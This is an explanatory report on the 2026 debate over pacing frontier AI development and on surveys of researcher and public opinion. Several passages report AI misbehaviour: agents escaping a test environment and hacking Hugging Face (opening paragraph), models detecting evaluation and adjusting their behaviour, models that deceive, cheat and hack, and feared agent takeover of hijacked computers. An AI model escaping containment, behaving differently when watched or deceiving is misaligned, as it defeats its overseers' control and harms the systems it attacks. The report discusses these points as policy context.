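A security failure that summer had helped change their minds. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself.

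### From the July letter to the September essay

The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI development, and the signatories wanted the world to have the option of taking more time.

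*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a letter about tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, set no date or threshold for using the tools, and left open who would decide to use them. People who wanted to use the tools immediately could therefore sign alongside people who hoped never to need them. In the comments under the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google asked only that people be intentional about how they introduce AI.

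Still, the signatories asked a particular government to do particular work, which went further than the 2023 extinction statement. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge. Researchers who privately favour coordination can do little about it while each thinks the others don't favour it.

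On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the initial training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post that people viewed more than 100 million times. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he suggested pacing agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.)

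Coxon's testimony is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of any wrongdoing. He told an interviewer that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he worried about where competitive pressure was leading.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI, as Amodei had done at Anthropic. Demis Hassabis supported the general direction. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that Musk's comment backs the argument without outlining a policy.

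### The argument for pacing

The argument starts from a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Developers use a model to write code and prepare data for the next model. If that next model is a better researcher, the one after it arrives sooner, and so on. Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. Anthropic has for years used models to make calculations on its chips more efficient. At the extreme, a model would build its successor without any human taking part or understanding the process. He thinks AI can't yet do that but may be able to soon.

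There is some evidence that the loop has started, though it is one estimate for one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

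Safety work then has to keep up. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year, and researchers need a year to find and fix each generation's faults. If development doubles in speed and safety work does not, after two years the company has built four generations but fixed the faults of only two. AI could also speed up safety research enough to prevent this backlog. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and raising a test score is easier to specify than finding out what a model would do if nobody were watching. Coxon said that models now routinely detect when researchers are evaluating them and take that into account.

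A company that sees all this still has a reason not to stop. By Amodei's estimate, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that stops for half a year loses its position, and its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. Roussel and colleagues modelled the same race between states.

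Amodei proposes three ways out of it. First, outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, so companies could trust each other's promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Because competitors who agree to hold back risk breaking competition law, he asks for an antitrust waiver, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

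He did not support a slowdown in 2023 because, he says, extra time would have been of little use then. He compares studying the alignment of those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can use them to study how such behaviour arises, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning could always justify delaying a slowdown a little longer, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models, but the Hugging Face breach has made him unwilling to wait. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

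### The law and the delay

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei outlined a law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to let evaluators in. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

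The most novel part is a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly stronger model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. Under a 90-day rule, if a company finished a model on 1 March, its capability researchers would have to keep working with the previous one until the end of May. Safety researchers could use the new one at once. The rule would directly slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next.

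Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

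*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the other leading companies made statements within hours. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. They argued that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

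### Why Sacks and Trump oppose it

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had replied "go ahead" to the September essay within a day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is growing. He said they can stop without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He thought caution was good business, because they would face enormous liability if one of their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and because customers don't want unpredictable models. He added that demanding a regulatory framework as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

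The point about the lead is good, because the further ahead the two companies are, the less a delay hurts them. Anthropic's postponed training run shows that a company can do at least a little alone. But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", while telling them to stop pretending they needed an exemption from antitrust law. A second opinion piece, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), takes his side but concedes that, without an exemption, competitors who discussed how fast to move would have a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

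Liability is also a weak deterrent for the largest harms. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so once an accident would be large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of being sued for even greater damage adds little deterrence.

Sacks also alleges regulatory capture. He says tests and audits have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit that costs $20 million (an invented figure) would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that brings in $20 million. The second Townhall piece cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. In November Sacks added that the rules might suit a company with a single family of models but not the many small, customised models that businesses use.

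How far this applies depends on which models a law would cover. Rules that bind only frontier developers impose no audit costs on a firm that adapts a small model for accountants. They could still be a barrier to a challenger trying to reach the frontier, which is when its competition would matter most to Anthropic.

Trump objected for a different reason. Within three days of the September essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax", and he said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express. If winning the race against China decides everything, almost any slowdown that risks the lead is a mistake. The columnist points out that this belief also makes agreement harder, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a bigger prize for the winner leaves fewer situations in which either side would choose to pause.

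Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is using regulation to entrench itself, because rules that ruined the company wouldn't entrench it. The columnist answers Trump with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, which supports Sacks.

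President Trump later softened his tone more than his policy. At the White House on 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord that favoured embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in early November that Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

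### China and open models

China's foreign ministry dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

That reading has a basis in the essay. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He wants American companies to have a wider lead so that they have room to slow down. But Chinese leaders are unlikely to see much goodwill in an offer to negotiate that comes with chip controls. A columnist in The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism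 using Roussel and colleagues' model. In that model, when the leading state would pause and the trailing state would race, a chip shortage does not change what the trailing state wants. That changes only if the trailing state comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

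Any agreement would also need verification. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The columnist writes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. On this view, Amodei's speed limit might work among companies that admit evaluators, but there is no obvious way to extend it to a rival state that doesn't. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in November.

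Defenders of open models have a separate complaint. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and modify them. According to Willison (2026), supporters published an open letter in July, before the employees' letter, that placed open models in the long tradition of people learning from existing technology and improving it. Anthropic did not sign and responded that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but again warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

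Even without a ban, open developers may be unable to follow rules written for companies that control their own models, because nobody can recall a downloaded file or place an evaluator with everyone who changes it. Safety advocates see this lack of control as a reason for stricter rules, since users can remove the safeguards. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies alone slowed down, open models could soon catch up, and the danger would arrive a little later from developers who are harder to supervise. If the rules covered open models too, critics would have more reason to fear for competition. Supporters of pacing have to choose whether to include open models, and Amodei's five principles don't settle the question.

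### The case for stopping altogether

Others think Amodei asks for far too little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) sets out the group's plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The United States would pause to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

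The two sides differ mainly over how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would help greatly, and that a lead of six to twelve months plus some coordination might provide much of that time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years. No American lead is that long, so he sees an agreement with China as almost essential. The weak point of his plan is that a failed negotiation would use up the lead that the fallback depends on.

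Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. His group also modelled how long the other measures would delay AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the postponement is slightly too low. Even so, on these estimates the postponement, which made the headlines, matters less than the waiting period.

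Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November offer, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days.

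Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause also have a gap. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country paused together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The blogger finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

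### Testing the charge of self-interest

Like Sacks, the investor Michael Burry saw self-interest in the companies' calls for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would hugely benefit Anthropic.

Several facts fit the charge. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei did not delay the sale despite his alarm. On 19 November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the training delay, so restraint evidently didn't frighten investors, although one day's trading can't show why they bought.

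The evaluators' independence is also open to question. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose and pay the evaluators, even though they don't make METR's findings wrong.

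Other facts fit badly with the idea of a cartel protecting Anthropic's position. Meta and Musk's xAI are behind the leaders and have no interest in protecting that position, yet Musk endorsed the essay and Meta AI's chief scientist signed the employees' letter. Followers gain when a leader slows down, so this support doesn't prove altruism. But it would be strange for the leader to design a cartel that lets weaker members catch up. The waiting period would also help them catch up, since it binds whichever company has just built the strongest model.

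In September Townhall complained that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In his November essay, Amodei argued that obeying an AI law should not shield companies from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for protection from liability and for federal law to override stricter state laws.

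Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. Townhall replies that Coxon once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, and that groups funded through another investor, Jaan Tallinn, were the first to spread his post. These connections deserve little weight, because Tallinn also helped set up the institute that in 2023 asked every laboratory, including Anthropic, to stop training its strongest models.

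Karpf's version of the charge is the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that it cannot be aligned with Amodei's financial interest. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this objection, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models.

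Evidence about motives has to come from cases where safety and profit conflict. One may arise in January, because Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic still waits, self-interest would be a poor explanation. Its lobbying over the details of a bill would also be evidence. Sacks's case would be weaker if Anthropic supported exempting small developers and using evaluators paid by someone other than the company, and stronger if it quietly opposed either. The clearest test would be whether Anthropic still wants to limit the pace of AI development after it has lost the lead.

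### How the camps have changed since 2023

The 2023 letter asked companies to pause voluntarily and governments to step in if they refused. In 2026 the heads of those companies want the government to step in, while Sacks tells them to slow down voluntarily. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and people in the White House had come to see AI leaders as a political liability.

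The industry is divided. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented two days before the September essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. At the other end, VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Their views are closer to the AI Futures Project's than to Amodei's.

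People who used to distrust one another have also begun to cooperate. In the podcast transcript ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that the political left long saw AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She thinks anger about data centres then merged with alarm about the Hugging Face breach. Senator Bernie Sanders took up the cause on the left, and Tucker Carlson, on the right, hosted Nate Soares, who warns that superintelligence would be fatal. Sun's account is one observer's impression of prominent people, and it doesn't show how voters line up.

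The US government has also imposed some restraints itself. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. These measures applied to particular existing models, whereas the proposal Trump rejected three months later was a general limit on how fast companies build new ones.

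## How AI researchers divide over the pace of development

Open letters and resignations reveal the views of people who want to be heard, but learning what the rest of the field thinks requires asking other researchers. The most direct attempt to ask them about pace dates from October 2023, seven months after the pause letter.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent a survey invitation to everyone it could trace who had published the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered each person $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 people replied, 15 per cent of those with working addresses.

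Each respondent received a random selection of questions, so most never saw the one about pace. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming a change of speed would affect all projects equally. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 675 responses. Grace and colleagues excluded the 29 people who chose "other", and the published percentages fit the remaining 646. The head counts below are calculated from those percentages.

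| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

In total, 248 people wanted faster progress and 224 wanted slower progress. The 95 per cent margin of error on that gap of 24 is about 43 people, so the result is effectively a tie.

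The question measures what pace researchers would prefer, not whether they support a policy. AI Impacts asked them to assume that every project would change speed together, which removed the worry about rivals, one of the main objections to the pause letter. A researcher could choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose any slowdown by one country or company. The wording also doesn't separate training from release or use. "Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023. If development has since sped up, as METR estimated for Anthropic, someone who was content with the pace in 2023 might want a slowdown now without having changed their mind.

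### How polarised the answers are

The variance score from the start of the report can be worked out from these percentages. Code the answers from −2 for "much slower" to 2 for "much faster". (Coding them from 1 to 5 gives the same score, because only the distances between answers matter.) The average answer is

$$\mu = \frac{-2(4.8) - 29.9 + 22.8 + 2(15.6)}{100} = 0.145,$$

slightly on the faster side of "current speed". The variance is the average of the squared codes minus the square of that average:

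$$\frac{4(4.8) + 29.9 + 22.8 + 4(15.6)}{100} - 0.145^2 \approx 1.32.$$

The largest variance possible on this scale is 4, so $P = 1.32/4 \approx 0.33$.

Now merge "much" and "somewhat", which leaves 34.7 per cent for slower, 26.9 per cent for the current speed and 38.4 per cent for faster. The three-answer formula gives

$$P = 0.347 + 0.384 - (0.384 - 0.347)^2 \approx 0.73.$$

The same 646 people look fairly united on the longer scale, where an even spread would score 0.5, and slightly polarised on the shorter one, where it would score 0.67. This is because most of those who wanted a change (nearly three quarters) wanted a modest one, as in the invented Group E. Respondents were evenly split on whether development should be faster or slower, but four in five chose the current speed or one of the options next to it.

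However, strong views were more common among those who wanted faster progress, which people who knew the field only through its open letters might not have expected. About two in five of this group wanted progress to be "much faster", whereas only one in seven of those who wanted slower progress wanted it "much slower".

Researchers agreed much more about safety research, meaning work intended mainly to reduce the risks of AI rather than make it more capable. Of 1,329 people, 70 per cent wanted society to give it more priority and 8 per cent wanted less. Those answers score 0.24 with five options and 0.40 with three. In 2016, 49 per cent had wanted more. Researchers probably agree more easily on this because funding safety research doesn't require slowing AI development.

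### Hope and fear in the same people

Grace and colleagues found few signs that AI researchers are split between a camp sure that AI will go well and a camp sure that it will go badly. They asked respondents to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent of probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

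Of the researchers surveyed, 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. While 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent.

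Someone with estimates like these could reasonably want either faster or slower progress. As the arithmetic on delay showed, the choice depends on how much a slower pace would reduce the danger, and AI Impacts did not ask about that.

The answers may also have changed since the survey. In the 14 months between the 2022 survey and this one, the date by which respondents as a group gave such machines an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. These estimates also depended on wording. Respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts tried only one wording of the question about pace, so nobody knows how much those answers depend on phrasing.

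### "As quickly as possible"

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 people who had recently written AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses replies from 4,260 of them. More than three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States.

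Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 29 per cent of the researchers surveyed were in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible and about 40 per cent were against it.

The 40 per cent who rejected "as quickly as possible" could include researchers who like the present pace or even want a slightly faster one. The 29 per cent who agreed is the more surprising figure, because it is almost twice the share who chose "much faster" in 2023. Some of them may have understood the phrase to mean as quickly as is safe. The question had no "slower" option, so it did not measure how many researchers wanted a slowdown.

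When respondents to this survey were asked to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 1.6 per cent mentioned the speed of development, and only 1.0 per cent worried that progress might stall.

About half of the respondents (51 per cent) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person, was inevitable. As a group, they were more likely than the other researchers to want development as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent), two views that public debate usually assigns to opposite camps. The other researchers worried more about hype.

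### Researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from 2023 surveys of the British public to compare researchers' answers with the public's. Researchers were much more positive. Tech Brew reports that 54 per cent of them thought AI's benefits exceeded its risks, 33 per cent thought the two about equal, and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. Among the British public, 28 per cent thought the risks greater, and 36 per cent did not believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1 per cent of researchers shared.

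The public and researchers agreed more on their fears about AI than on their hopes for it. Both groups most often picked disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as harms. After those, the public chose worse customer service, while researchers chose less social contact.

Researchers were stricter than the public on one issue, the data used to train models. 47 per cent of those at universities and 43 per cent of those in industry thought companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. 37 per cent of the British public agreed, though a quarter answered "don't know". The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but the team found no substantial difference between British researchers and the rest on any major issue.

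### What the 3 per cent means

The survey's best-known result is that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives in politics and the media. Karanam, a member of the team, titled a piece on the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

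The evidence does not fully support that answer. A person can think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys also had similar results on disinformation. When AI Impacts asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

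The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. The largest category, malicious use, reached only 10.6 per cent. The team counted existential risk (3.4 per cent) separately from alignment and control (4.0 per cent), general fears that AI is unsafe (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). One answer in the "safety" category warned that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Merging these four categories would give at most 10 per cent, about as many as malicious use, and the total could be less because some answers fell into several categories. Even on this generous count, nine in ten researchers named something else, so merging the categories does not overturn the finding that most of them worry more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control.

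### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on events such as human extinction. In their view, this treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and diverse their opinions are, and leaves no room for them to describe the risks in other terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had earlier criticised the survey's framing and its links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly concentrated on AI as a threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey.

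Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the worry that the survey results are biased because people who fear extinction would be keener to take part. She points out that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, and that only about one in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had hardly thought about the subject, the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was still 5 per cent. She accepts that experts' forecasts are unreliable, but argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on guesses about the future.

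Her evidence is strong against the charge of a skewed sample but weaker against the complaint about framing, since all participants saw the same kind of question. That complaint matters less for the question about pace, however, because researchers were giving a preference rather than a forecast.

Grace also thinks her method is stronger than UCL's, and gives the response rates as 15 per cent for her AI Impacts survey and 4 per cent for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL rate as 7.6 per cent, which is the share of invited researchers who started the questionnaire; 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis. Counting everyone who finished, the rates are about 5 per cent for UCL and 14 per cent for AI Impacts. Grace's survey therefore has the higher response rate, though most of the researchers invited to each survey did not complete it.

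Nonresponse biases a survey only if the people who decline hold different views from those who take part. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, it invited people who declined to take part to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. If many others declined for that reason, the survey would understate support for faster AI development, but 12 answers are too few to show whether they did.

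### The researchers whom both surveys mostly miss

Neither survey reveals much about the people who build frontier models. AI Impacts looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as in that sample. UCL's respondents were mostly academics, and those who worked in companies were more likely than the others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. That makes the 2026 letter from AI company employees harder to predict from survey data.

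For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at the frontier companies and those at universities held different views, and the interviewees disagreed about how to govern the technology.

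In 2023 AI Impacts asked 299 people about a related argument, that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be right, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. The interviews by Field and colleagues show that concern about this feedback loop was common among leading researchers a year before Amodei made it the centre of his case for pacing. They can't show that opinion had shifted since the survey, because Field and colleagues chose prominent people and asked a different question.

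The AAAI surveyed 475 of its members in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Asked to choose, 77 per cent put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. An accelerationist could make the same choice, since few people want a product whose risks are unacceptable, so this result is not a reliable measure of support for restraint.

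### Economists and foreign policy experts

People who study markets and governments may know more than AI researchers about whether anyone could slow AI development, though they know less about how models work. The Kent Clark Center asked a mostly European panel of prominent economists whether slowing the use and implementation of AI would be a better way to assess its harms than letting companies deploy it and checking afterwards. Ten agreed, 11 disagreed, 18 were uncertain and 8 did not answer.

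Many of their comments concern feasibility. Olivier Blanchard was unsure what slowing AI use would mean in practice or how anyone could enforce it. Lubos Pastor, who disagreed, thought a country could slow only its own development and would soon fall behind. Christian Leuz, who was uncertain, also doubted that a slowdown would work internationally, but warned that restraint would become harder once AI companies had large profits and lobbying power. AI Impacts had told its respondents to disregard this difficulty. Its tie therefore reflects researchers' different preferences about pace, while the economists' uncertainty reflects doubts among several of them that anyone could choose the pace.

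In the same poll, most of the economists who voted did favor some government action: 30 of the 39 supported American antitrust investigations of the dominant AI companies.

In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how they expected AI to affect the world order by 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46 per cent expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. Few took a position in between, so these experts were much closer to being polarised than the AI researchers in any of the surveys of that group.

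The experts disagreed about how widely frontier AI will spread, and the answer affects the choice of policy. If it stays expensive and concentrated, a limit on training needs the cooperation of a handful of companies and governments. If it spreads, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience becomes stronger. The experts were more united in their pessimism about institutions. Only 5 per cent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

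### After the September 2026 calls

Only one survey, a small one, has measured AI researchers' opinions since the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down.

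In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same survey, in which case more than a tenth of the respondents wanted to stop altogether.

The field may have moved towards restraint since 2023, when 35 per cent wanted slower progress, but the two surveys are hard to compare. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. Cybernews also surveyed only 103 people, so the margin of error on the 40 per cent is more than nine points either way, even if they were a random sample of the field.

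The other answers mix hope and fear, much like those AI Impacts found. Playtech reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad.

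## Where AI experts and the public differ

In University College London's survey, researchers and the British public agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the United States in 2024, when it put the same questions to AI experts and ordinary adults. The two groups were 39 percentage points apart on whether AI would be good for the country, but few in either group expected it to be good for elections or news.

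### Pew's paired survey

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 U.S. adults. To find the experts, they listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and contacted those who lived in the United States. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, so some of the experts may never have trained a model. The public sample came from a panel that Pew Research Center recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and Pew weighted the answers to match the adult population. It couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, so the experts' percentages describe only the people who replied.

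| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
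| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
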